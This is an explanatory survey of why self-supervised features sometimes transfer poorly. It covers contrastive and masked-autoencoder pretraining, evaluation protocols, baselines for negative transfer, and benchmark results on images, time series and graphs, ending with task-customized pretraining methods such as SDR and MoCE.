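# Why self-supervised features can transfer poorly: negative transfer, feature suppression and cosine similarity

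## How self-supervised pretraining works and what counts as negative transfer

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data without human labels. A program alters each input or hides part of it, and the network learns to match the altered versions or fill in the missing part. Practitioners then reuse the network on a different problem, called the downstream task, for which they usually have far fewer labelled examples. A network pretrained on a million unlabelled photographs might become the starting point for a classifier of crop diseases. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) defines transferability as the ability to gain knowledge from one task and reuse it to lower the error on another. Pretraining often does lower the error, but sometimes the error barely changes, and sometimes the pretrained network ends up worse than one that started from random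 weights. Most explanations of the bad cases point to some detail of the pretraining step.

### A contrastive training step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced SimCLR, a method that learns by comparing images, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). At each training step, the program takes a batch of images and makes two random augmentations, or views, of each one. To make a view, it crops and resizes the image, sometimes flips it, distorts the colours and blurs it. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. The default batch of 4,096 images produces 8,192 views, so each view has one positive partner and 8,190 negatives.

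The encoder, by default a convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation **h** of 2,048 numbers. A projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, maps **h** to an embedding **z** of 128 numbers, and SimCLR computes the loss on **z**. After pretraining, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the encoder, because **z** has lost information that **h** still contains.

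SimCLR compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions; their lengths drop out. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ is a positive constant called the temperature and the sum runs over every view in the batch except i itself. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classification problem in which the candidates are all the other views and the right answer is j. The name InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018); Chen and colleagues call their version, with cosine similarity and a temperature, NT-Xent. The optimiser averages the loss over all positive pairs, adjusts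 the encoder and the head to lower it, and moves on to the next batch.

Suppose, for example, that a view has cosine similarity 0.9 with its positive partner and 0.1 and −0.2 with two negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and −0.4. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, totalling 7.94. The positive's share is 6.05 / 7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is −ln 0.76, about 0.27. Equal shares for all three candidates would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. The gradient pulls the view towards its partner and pushes it away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share, so the negative at 0.1 gets about 65% of the push. At a temperature of 0.1 it would get about 95%, because a lower temperature concentrates training on the closest negatives.

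*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) points out that without scaling embeddings to length one, a network could make the softmax as sharp as it liked just by lengthening them. The paper also splits the loss into two properties, alignment and uniformity. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together. Wang and Isola measure it by raising the distance between the two embeddings to some power and averaging over positive pairs. Uniformity means that all the embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere. They measure it by the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs of inputs, where f(x) is the normalised embedding and t is a positive constant. This value is lowest when the spread is even. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss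 minus the logarithm of that number tends to a sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimises the other. No encoder can achieve both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment puts every augmentation of an image at the same point and leaves gaps between the points.

### A masked-autoencoder step

Reconstruction methods need no pairs and no similarity function. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts an image into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them at random. The encoder, a transformer, processes only the remaining 49 patches. A smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the encoder's output and 147 copies of a placeholder vector, each carrying the position of a missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between predicted and true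 pixel values, computed only on the missing patches. After pretraining, He and colleagues discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images.

The masking ratio is deliberately high because neighbouring patches look so alike that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures, without learning much about objects. The random mask also largely replaces the augmentation used in SimCLR. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, accuracy was 84.0% with only a centre crop and 84.9% with random cropping.

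### Three ways to test features

A low pretraining loss does not guarantee useful features, so researchers test the features on labelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists three common protocols. The nearest-neighbour test labels a new image by a vote among the labelled images whose features lie closest, with no further training. A linear probe trains a linear classifier on the frozen features. Fine-tuning adds a new linear layer to the encoder and trains the whole network on the downstream labels.

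Each test uses a different definition of good features. *Learning by Sorting* (2023) explains that the nearest-neighbour score depends on local structure, or how often an image's neighbours share its class, while the linear probe measures whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. A class can form several scattered clumps that all sit on one side of a flat boundary, or a single clump that no flat boundary separates from the other classes. Fine-tuning tests whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point for further training, so the features don't have to be ready for use.

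Linear-probe and nearest-neighbour scores can differ a good deal for the same model. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports ImageNet results for two methods that train on positive pairs alone, both using a ResNet-50 pretrained for 100 epochs. SimSiam scores 68.2% with a linear probe and 57.5% with nearest neighbours, while DINO scores 71.9% and 66.3%. DINO's lead is therefore 3.7 points with the linear probe and 8.8 points with nearest neighbours.

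Linear probing and fine-tuning can lead to different conclusions about how well a pretrained model transfers. He et al. varied the depth of the masked autoencoder's decoder from one block to eight. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. If the decoder is shallow, some of that specialisation falls to the encoder's last layers, which hurts a linear probe, but fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task. Fine-tuning only the encoder's last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, outperformed the masked autoencoder under linear probing but did worse when one or more blocks were fine-tuned.

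Part of this gap comes from which of the model's outputs the probe uses. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that linear probes underestimate masked-image models because the useful information is spread over the patch outputs, while a standard probe uses a single summary vector. An attention probe, which learns how to weight the patches before classifying, recovers some of that information.

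He and colleagues call linear-probe and fine-tuning results "largely uncorrelated", but they compared only variants of a single method. The tests agree better across a wider set of models. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 pretrained models under each protocol. Nearest-neighbour and linear-probe rankings had a correlation of 0.99 once the researchers normalised the features, which particularly helped masked-image models. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet agreed least with the other protocols, with an average correlation of 0.79. The linear probe was the best single predictor of rankings on other datasets (0.85 on average), but fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels better predicted how well a model would fine-tune on those datasets.

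Fine-tuning can also do poorly on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that when the difference is large, a fine-tuned network can do worse than a linear probe on the same encoder. Fine-tuning adapts the features to the training examples and can distort them in directions those examples do not cover. Good features can therefore look bad under either fine-tuning or a linear probe, so a claim of poor transfer should state the evaluation protocol.

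### Negative transfer and its baselines

Calling transfer negative also requires a baseline. The idea that transfer can do harm predates modern self-supervised learning. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005), in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, trained a classifier to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They had 3,966 examples from 21 people, some from a military exercise and some from a university. In each run they chose one person as the target, trained on between 2 and 32 of that person's examples, and added all the data from another person. The baseline was a classifier trained on the target person's examples alone. Data from a similar person helped, but data from a dissimilar person often made the classifier worse than this baseline.

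Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this comparison into a definition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

$$R(A(S, T)) - R(A(\varnothing, T))$$

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive.

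The definition uses the same algorithm on both sides of the comparison so that any difference comes from the source data. If it compared the best possible algorithm with source data against the best possible one without, negative transfer would never occur, because the first could always ignore the source data and match the second. If it compared one particular algorithm with the best target-only method, a weak algorithm would show negative transfer even if it made no use of the source data.

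The gap can widen while the model trained with source data improves, because the model trained without it can improve faster. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the source data were product images from Amazon's website, and the target data were photographs of the same kinds of object taken with an SLR camera. They corrupted the source images and their labels, each with probability 0.7, and trained a network on source and target together. With no target labels, this network reached 21.3% accuracy, 17.2 percentage points above the target-only version, which could do little better than guess. With labels for half of the target training images, it reached 70.6%, but the target-only version reached about 89%, so adding the source data lowered accuracy by 18.8 points.

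Rosenstein and colleagues saw the opposite trend: the harm faded as target examples accumulated. The difference probably comes from the algorithms. The 2005 classifier could loosen the tie between two people's models when the data showed that they differed, whereas the network in the later experiment had no way to discount the corrupted examples. When Wang and colleagues added one, the harm mostly vanished. More labels can therefore increase or reduce negative transfer, and a result found with a thousand labels may not hold with a hundred.

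The definition comes from work that usually trains on source and target data together. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, note that the meaning of "negative transfer" varies by field. In multi-task learning, it refers to tasks interfering with one another during joint training. In continual learning, old tasks can interfere with new ones, or new tasks with old ones. When a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, it means that something from pretraining hurts the downstream task. In that setting, A is the fine-tuning procedure, and leaving out the source data means starting from random weights.

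Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, pretrained networks with seven methods on a large collection of time series and compared them with networks trained from scratch, keeping the architecture and training budget equal. After fine-tuning on classification, the pretrained network did better in 42 of 63 pairings of method and dataset. On forecasting, it had the lower squared error in only 3 of 35. By frequency, the forecasting result is among the clearest cases of negative transfer in the literature, though win counts don't measure how large the losses were.

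Many papers compare a pretrained network with one pretrained on different data, rather than with one trained from scratch. This comparison can show which pretraining data worked better, but not whether either set did harm. In an invented example, a network has 30% error when trained from scratch, 20% when pretrained on satellite images and 15% when pretrained on everyday photographs. Pretraining on satellite images gives an error five points higher than pretraining on photographs, but still ten points lower than training from scratch.

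Supervised pretraining, in which the network first learns from labelled images, is another common baseline. On ADE20K, a benchmark where the model must assign a class to every pixel, He and colleagues measured 49.1 points for MoCo v3 and 49.9 for supervised pretraining with the same large transformer. Supervised pretraining did slightly better, but negative transfer in the strict sense means doing worse than a network trained from scratch. Without a score for such a network, we can't tell whether MoCo v3 helped or hurt.

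The baseline trained from scratch also needs careful tuning. He et al. report that their large transformer was hard to train from scratch on ImageNet and needed strong regularisation to reach 82.5% accuracy. Almost any pretraining would have looked helpful against a poorly tuned baseline, and real negative transfer could go unnoticed.

Frozen features need a separate control, because a linear probe trains far fewer weights than a full network and may score lower for that reason alone. Major and colleagues compare each probe with the same probe on a frozen encoder with random weights. On one of their five anomaly-detection datasets, all seven pretrained encoders scored below the random one on two of the three measures. Some recent studies include several of these comparisons. For example, *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) reports results for a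 linear probe, an attention probe, fine-tuning and training from scratch.

The phrase "feature complexity" recurs in explanations of poor transfer and can mean two things. The first is the complexity of a feature, which is how hard a property of the input is to learn. Object shape, for example, is harder to learn than overall colour. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) refers to "easy-to-learn" features in this sense. The second is the complexity of the feature map, which is how sharply the features change as the input changes. The usual measure here is an expected Lipschitz constant, C(f), roughly the change in output per unit of change in input.

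## How well self-supervised features transfer in large comparisons

The best self-supervised image models usually transfer well to other classification tasks. Results are more mixed for weaker models, other tasks and other kinds of data. Large image studies mostly use supervised pretraining as their baseline. Recent studies of time series and graphs instead use networks with random weights, and some of their pretrained networks do worse than this baseline.

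### Image benchmarks of 2020 and 2021

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) tested 13 self-supervised models on 40 downstream tasks. Each model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs without their labels, and the baseline was a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same photographs with labels. The tasks included classification with many labelled examples and with only a few, object detection, and two tasks that need a prediction for every pixel.

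With many labelled examples and a linear probe, the best self-supervised model beat the supervised one on 10 of 11 datasets. On a dataset of car models, it scored 58.6% against 44.9%. The exception was a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where supervised features scored 91.5% against 89.4%.

Picking the best of 13 models for each dataset overstates how well self-supervised models generally transfer, though. Only four of the 13 had a higher average score across the 11 datasets than the supervised baseline's 73.8%. The averages ranged from 78.9% for DeepCluster-v2, which learns by predicting which cluster an image belongs to, down to 56.7% for PCL-v1, another clustering method. After fine-tuning, only three models beat the baseline, and the best model's lead shrank to one point.

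The number of labels also matters. Ericsson and colleagues gave each model 20 labelled images from each of five classes and assigned new images to the class with the nearest average features. Supervised features won on eight of the ten datasets reused from the earlier test. On the car dataset they scored 82.7% and the best self-supervised model scored 71.0%, although the linear probe had favoured self-supervision by almost 14 points. On four datasets that look less like ImageNet (crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays), the best self-supervised model won on all four. Some of these wins mean little in practice. On the X-rays, for example, it scored 31.5% and the supervised model 29.3%, while guessing would give 20%.

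Researchers often choose a model by its ImageNet accuracy, so Ericsson and colleagues checked how well that accuracy predicts transfer. The correlation was high for classification with many labels and weaker for classification with few labels, object detection and estimating the orientation of surfaces. It was very slight for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and absent for skin lesions. MoCo-v1, a contrastive model with the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy of the 13 (60.6%), scored highest on skin lesions at 53.8%, while SwAV, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy (75.3%), scored 47.1%.

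Segmentation reversed the ranking even more sharply. It is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. PCL-v1 had the worst average under the linear probe but the best segmentation score, 29.8 points. The supervised baseline scored 25.6 and beat only one of the 13 models. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because Ericsson and colleagues used published models that differed in augmentation and training length (200 to 1,000 epochs).

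In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) controlled the training more closely. They compared MoCo v2, a contrastive model, with a network trained on ImageNet labels using cross-entropy loss. They also tested a contrastive loss that uses labels, and combinations of these objectives. The 12 downstream datasets included satellite and medical images, handwritten characters and sketches.

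With a linear probe, the cross-entropy network had the lowest average of the five, 75.7%. The best model scored 5.6 points higher, but it used labels as well as self-supervision. Fine-tuning almost closed the gap, with self-supervised pretraining averaging 88.4% and cross-entropy 88.1%. With only 1,000 labelled training images, the averages were 70.8% and 69.8%.

Their test with five labelled images per class helps explain the few-label results in the earlier benchmark. They pretrained a smaller network on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 38,000 training images. On the 12 downstream datasets, self-supervised features averaged 61.2% and cross-entropy features 60.0%. But on test images from Mini-ImageNet, cross-entropy features scored 72.5% and self-supervised features 67.7%. In both studies, supervised features did best when labels were scarce and the new task resembled ImageNet.

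Islam and colleagues suggest that supervised training pulls images of the same class so close together that it discards detail another task may need. As evidence, they show that the last layers resemble the early layers more in the contrastive networks than in the cross-entropy network, and that images of one class form looser clusters in the contrastive networks. They also varied the weight of the self-supervised term in a combined loss. ImageNet accuracy peaked at a weight of 1 and average transfer accuracy at a weight of 2, so variation within a class seems to help transfer only up to a point. Augmentation explains little of the difference in transfer between the networks, since stronger augmentation raised the cross-entropy network's linear-probe average by only 0.2 points.

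### Time series and graphs

The main comparisons in both image studies lack a network trained from scratch, so they can't show negative transfer in the strict sense, but the time-series study by Major and colleagues can. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on about 680,000 series from the Monash archive, a public collection of real-world data, and repeated most runs with five random seeds. The baseline is again training from scratch for fine-tuning and a frozen random encoder for probes.

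The table shows how often the pretrained network won, counting each pairing of a pretraining method with a dataset once. The F1 scores for anomaly detection combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. Event-wise F1 counts whole anomalous segments, while point-adjusted F1 gives credit for a whole segment if the model flags any moment in it.

| Task and measure | Linear probe | Probe with a small network | Fine-tuning |
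|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 29 of 63 (46%) | 25 of 63 (40%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Forecasting, squared error | 9 of 49 (18%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Anomaly detection, event-wise F1 | 33 of 35 (94%) | 34 of 35 (97%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Anomaly detection, point-adjusted F1 | 19 of 35 (54%) | 26 of 35 (74%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |

In classification, frozen pretrained features performed worse than random ones more often than they performed better, but the same pretrained weights were usually a better starting point for fine-tuning. Most of the large gains under the linear probe came from datasets of handwriting, digits and gestures.

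LeJEPA had some of the largest gains and some of the largest losses. It trains an encoder to give similar features to two views of a series, while a second loss term pushes the features towards a normal distribution. Under the linear probe, it had the highest accuracy on five of the nine classification datasets, but after fine-tuning it led on only two. Its linear-probe accuracy on the handwriting dataset was more than three times that of the random encoder. In forecasting, it never beat the random encoder, and on one dataset its squared error was about twice as high. Major and colleagues suggest that the second loss term separates classes well but loses the point-to-point continuity that forecasting needs.

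A mismatch between the pretraining data and the target may partly explain the poor forecasting results. Under the linear probe, pretraining on data from the target domain beat pretraining on the Monash archive in 34 of 49 pairs and lost in 11. A larger encoder didn't help in a single-seed test, where a 24-layer transformer beat the eight-layer one in only 3 of 21 forecasting comparisons.

In *GSTBench*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations. A graph neural network updates a node's features by combining them with its neighbours' features. Song and colleagues pretrained such networks on a citation graph of about 100 million papers, then tested them on eight other graphs. Five resembled the pretraining data: four citation graphs and one graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science. The other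 three came from online shops.

They compared five pretraining methods:

- GraphMAE hides the features of some nodes and reconstructs them from the neighbours.
- VGAE compresses the graph into random variables and reconstructs its links.
- GRACE is contrastive and matches nodes across two altered copies of the graph.
- DGI is also contrastive and matches nodes to a summary of the whole graph, with corrupted inputs as negatives.
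- Link prediction trains the network to tell real links from missing ones.

The baseline was the same network with random weights, either frozen under a linear probe or trained fully on the downstream task. For classification, each model had five labelled nodes per class. The scores below are for a graph convolutional network, the simpler of the study's two architectures. The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always ranks the true link first.

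| Pretraining | Linear probe, similar graphs | Linear probe, shop graphs | Fine-tuned classification, similar graphs | Fine-tuned link prediction, similar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.3% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 0.720 |
| GraphMAE | 71.4% | 36.3% | 72.0% | 0.749 |
| VGAE | 68.4% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 0.691 |
| GRACE | 68.4% | 32.6% | 72.0% | 0.719 |
| DGI | 67.3% | 32.1% | 72.0% | 0.719 |
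| Link prediction | 68.7% | 33.7% | 71.8% | 0.739 |

GraphMAE was the most reliable method. It beat random weights under the linear probe on seven of the eight graphs with both architectures, and on the eighth it was 0.1 points behind. Its largest gain with the simpler architecture was on the Wikipedia graph, from 61.8% to 70.4%.

Song and colleagues report frequent negative transfer from the other methods, but most of the average losses are small. DGI lost one point on the similar graphs, while scores on single graphs often varied by two points or more with the random choice of labelled nodes. The averages may understate the harm because Song and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average classification accuracy on the downstream graphs. Their training curves show DGI's accuracy falling as pretraining continued.

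Pretraining with VGAE hurt performance most clearly. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict links, it scored 0.500 on the citation graph Citeseer, against 0.594 for training from scratch, and 0.476 on Cora, another citation graph, against 0.525. VGAE is a reconstruction method, so the results don't support a simple rule that reconstruction transfers and contrastive learning does not. Song and colleagues suspect a mismatch between pretraining, where VGAE scores a possible link by the dot product of two nodes' features, and the downstream task, where the model used a small trained network. Pretraining on link prediction with a small trained network raised the average.

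The random baseline was unusually strong here, which left less room for improvement. A language model had already turned each node's text into features, and a frozen graph network with random weights reached about 74% accuracy on Cora. After fine-tuning for classification, all six starting points scored within half a point of one another.

### Dense tasks can get worse during pretraining

Longer pretraining often improves image-level features, but it can make segmentation results worse. Islam and colleagues found that the average linear-probe accuracy of their contrastive models kept rising with more epochs, while the cross-entropy network gained very little after epoch 80.

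Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed 16 self-supervised methods through pretraining. Every ten epochs they trained a linear probe to label each part of an image. They repeated this on four segmentation datasets and compared the final checkpoint with the best one from the same run, so their baseline is an earlier version of the same network. The final checkpoint scored lower in almost every case, even where classification accuracy had kept improving. Some of the mIoU scores, in points, were:

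| Method | Dataset | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | PASCAL VOC | 51.1 | 5.9 |
| DINO | PASCAL VOC | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| I-JEPA | PASCAL VOC | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| BYOL | ADE20K | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | ADE20K | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| VICRegL | PASCAL VOC | 54.6 | 54.5 |

The best of many checkpoints will nearly always beat the last one, if only by chance, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence. On COCO-Stuff, another of the four datasets, eight of the 16 methods lost less than one point. The other eight lost between 1.7 and 22 points, which is hard to explain by noise.

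Overfitting to ImageNet does not explain the decline. When Dai and colleagues pretrained and tested DINO on the same dataset, COCO, the final checkpoint still scored 4.0 points below the best one. The decline also appeared when they trained the encoder further on the downstream task.

They trace it to two changes in the features of image patches. The features of different classes can start to overlap, or all the features can collapse into a few dimensions. The paper's theoretical analysis uses a classifier that assigns each patch to the nearest class centre. Its error is small when each class is compact relative to its distance from the next class, and when the features use many dimensions. Dai and colleagues turned these conditions into a score that needs no labels:

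$$\mathrm{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}$$

They compute it by grouping the patch features into clusters, which stand in for the unknown classes. M_inter is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster, and M_intra measures how widely each cluster spreads. M_dim is the effective number of dimensions. The constant λ puts the two parts of the score on a similar scale.

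The effective number of dimensions, M_dim, is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the singular values of the feature matrix divided by their sum. Each singular value measures how far the features extend in one independent direction. Four equal shares give an M_dim of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2 because almost all the variation lies in one direction. By these measures, MoCo v3's features collapsed, while DINO's classes became harder to separate.

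The score can be used in two remedies. One is to choose a checkpoint where the score peaks instead of using the final one by default. This raised mIoU by 3.0 points on average over the 16 methods and four datasets, or by about 2.0 points without MoCo v3. Choosing checkpoints with labelled test data gained 3.6 points but took almost 100 times as much computing. The score tracked mIoU poorly for some methods. For DINO on COCO-Stuff, the rank correlation between the two was zero, although the chosen checkpoint was still 4.1 points better than the last.

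The other remedy adds the score to the training loss to keep the patch features separate and spread out. Dai and colleagues trained with this loss for ten epochs, starting from the best checkpoint. This reversed the decline for iBOT, which combines masking with matching views, and for I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden patches.

Meta's DINOv3, a large image encoder from 2025, addresses the same problem with Gram anchoring. Late in training, an extra loss term keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint, but the features can still change.

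### Self-supervised and supervised features under distribution shift

A downstream task can also change after training, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder with a supervised baseline. They trained every network on the training split of the dataset under study, then froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on a small amount of shifted data. This tests whether the features still contain the useful information, not whether the original classifier would have used it.

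Their most extreme test joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. During training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone predicted the label. In the shifted data the pairing was random, and the classifier had to identify the photograph. Self-supervised features averaged 86.1% and autoencoders 79.9%. Supervised features averaged 51.5%, barely above chance, because the network had learned the digit and almost nothing about the photograph.

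This result depended on the new classifier. With a classifier trained on the original pairs, all three groups scored about 51%. The self-supervised encoders had kept information about the photograph, but a classifier could fit the perfectly matched pairs without using it. Someone who deployed such a model without any labelled examples of the shifted data would have seen no benefit.

The advantage was smaller on real data. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue scans from hospitals not used in training, self-supervised features averaged 89.8%, compared with 86.8% for supervised features. On FMoW, a set of satellite images from five continents, supervised features did better, with 35.6% accuracy on the worst-scoring group compared with 29.6% for self-supervised features.

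Shi and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell between the original and the shifted data. On FMoW, the supervised network lost 37.7 points and the self-supervised ones lost 9.1 on average. But these losses imply starting scores of about 73% and 39%, so the self-supervised networks had much less accuracy to lose. The supervised network was still more accurate after the shift.

The results changed when Shi and colleagues made the shift harder. They selected the training images so that the label depended on where an image came from, which gave the networks a misleading shortcut. Self-supervised features now led supervised ones by 80.9% to 73.4% on Camelyon17 and by 26.9% to 25.7% on FMoW. However, scores varied widely between self-supervised methods. On Camelyon17, SimCLR scored 85.8%, while BYOL scored 74.8%, close to the supervised network's 73.4%.

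Islam and colleagues found the opposite when they tested their ImageNet models on altered images without retraining the classifier. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the self-supervised model scored 26.5% and the cross-entropy network 35.8%. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the self-supervised model had an error rate of 68.9%, against 60.8% for the cross-entropy network. The self-supervised model was already behind on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 66.1% against 76.6%, so these scores don't show that the change in images hurt it more. Adding the self-supervised loss to cross-entropy training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 41.0%.

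## Pretraining on data unrelated to the task

In the forecasting tests by Major and colleagues, pretraining on data from the target domain usually beat pretraining on a large mixed archive. Image studies show a similar pattern, and a common explanation is limited capacity. An encoder has a fixed number of weights and output features, and pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, whatever the downstream task. If half of the photographs show animals, the encoder learns features for fur and beaks because they lower the loss on that half, even if its user only wants to tell aircraft models apart. This leaves less capacity for features of wings and engines.

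If this explanation is right, unrelated data should do the most harm on narrow tasks and harm a large network less than a small one.

### Half of ImageNet can beat the whole

Liu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Customized Self-Supervised Pre-training with Scalable Dynamic Routing*, split ImageNet's 1,000 classes in two. They kept together classes that share an ancestor at depth four in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Subset-A has 520 classes, mostly inanimate objects such as cars and aeroplanes, and Subset-B has 480, mostly plants and animals. They pretrained SimSiam on each subset and on the full dataset for the same number of epochs, then trained linear probes on the 11 classification datasets from Ericsson and colleagues' benchmark.

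The full dataset gave the best features for only five of the 11 downstream datasets. Subset-A was best for aircraft, cars and SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and Subset-B was best for flowers, pets and food. On SUN397, the only case where the paper states the size of the gap, the full dataset scored 7.83 points below Subset-A. The full dataset did worse in these cases even though its network saw more images and, with the number of epochs held equal, trained for about twice as many steps.

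Liu and colleagues call this negative transfer, although they did not compare with a network trained from scratch. Their remedy, Scalable Dynamic Routing (SDR), trains one large network that contains 256 sub-networks. They first sort the ImageNet photographs into 256 clusters of similar images, using features from an ordinary SimSiam encoder. The large network has four stages, each with a shared group of channels and four individual groups. Each sub-network uses the shared channels plus one individual group per stage, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Each sub-network trains on its own cluster, while the full network trains on all the images. Because a single cluster holds few images, an extra loss term trains each sub-network to predict the full network's features. Training all the sub-networks at once tended to make the features collapse, so Liu and colleagues add the sub-networks in phases.

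For a new task, a nearest-neighbour test on every sub-network selects the best one. On a dataset of food photographs, this search took 20 minutes on eight GPUs.

SDR raised average accuracy over the 11 datasets from 72.9% to 75.3% with SimSiam, and by 2.3 points to 78.2% with BYOL, another method that uses no negative pairs. Narrow tasks gained most, as the capacity explanation predicts. With SimSiam, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.1% on car models, but only from 89.1% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes.

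Picking the best of 256 networks could raise accuracy by itself, so the controls matter here. Liu and colleagues kept the design the same and changed only the images that each sub-network trained on:

| Network | Images for each sub-network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SimSiam | – | 72.9% |
| SDR | All of ImageNet | 72.5% |
| SDR | A random cluster | 70.7% |
| SDR | A cluster of similar images | 75.3% |

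Only the clusters of similar images helped, so the gain comes from matching data to the task. The best match was sometimes surprising. For aircraft, it was a cluster of flying things that included albatrosses and storks. Birds belong to Subset-B, which had done worse than Subset-A on aircraft, so an image's appearance seems to matter as well as its category. A cluster can also be too narrow. On SUN397, SDR gained 2.9 points, while simply using Subset-A gained 7.83.

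### The same split with a masked autoencoder

Masked autoencoders show the same effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-customized Masked AutoEncoder via Mixture of Cluster-conditional Experts*, repeated the split but this time fine-tuned the whole network on each downstream task. Pretraining on the full dataset was best on only two of the 11 tasks, both covering a wide range of objects. The inanimate half was best on aircraft, cars, scenes and textures, and the half with plants and animals on flowers, food, pets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give the numbers, and it again has no baseline trained from scratch.

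The remedy builds on a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer with several parallel copies, called experts, and uses a small gate to select which copy processes each input. The gate usually selects an expert separately for each image patch. This worked badly with a masked autoencoder. The gate's selections had little to do with what the images showed, and one expert dominated in 91.8% of the ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the gate sorted patches by colour, because the training target is raw pixel values.

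In their version, MoCE, the gate sends every patch from a cluster of images to the same expert. They sort ImageNet into 256 clusters using a pretrained masked autoencoder's features. Two layers have eight experts each. For a new task, Liu and colleagues use the pretrained autoencoder to assign the downstream images to clusters, then fine-tune the experts for the cluster that receives the most images. The resulting network is no larger than an ordinary one. Selecting the experts this way takes about one GPU-hour, compared with 288 for fine-tuning every candidate.

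The table compares MoCE with a standard masked autoencoder given the same extra training, and with a masked autoencoder that has about twice as many parameters.

| Model | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Average of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 72.7% | 84.5% | 77.3% | 91.2% | 83.1% |
| Masked autoencoder, twice the parameters | 74.4% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
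| MoCE | 78.7% | 88.6% | 84.7% | 90.6% | 85.5% |

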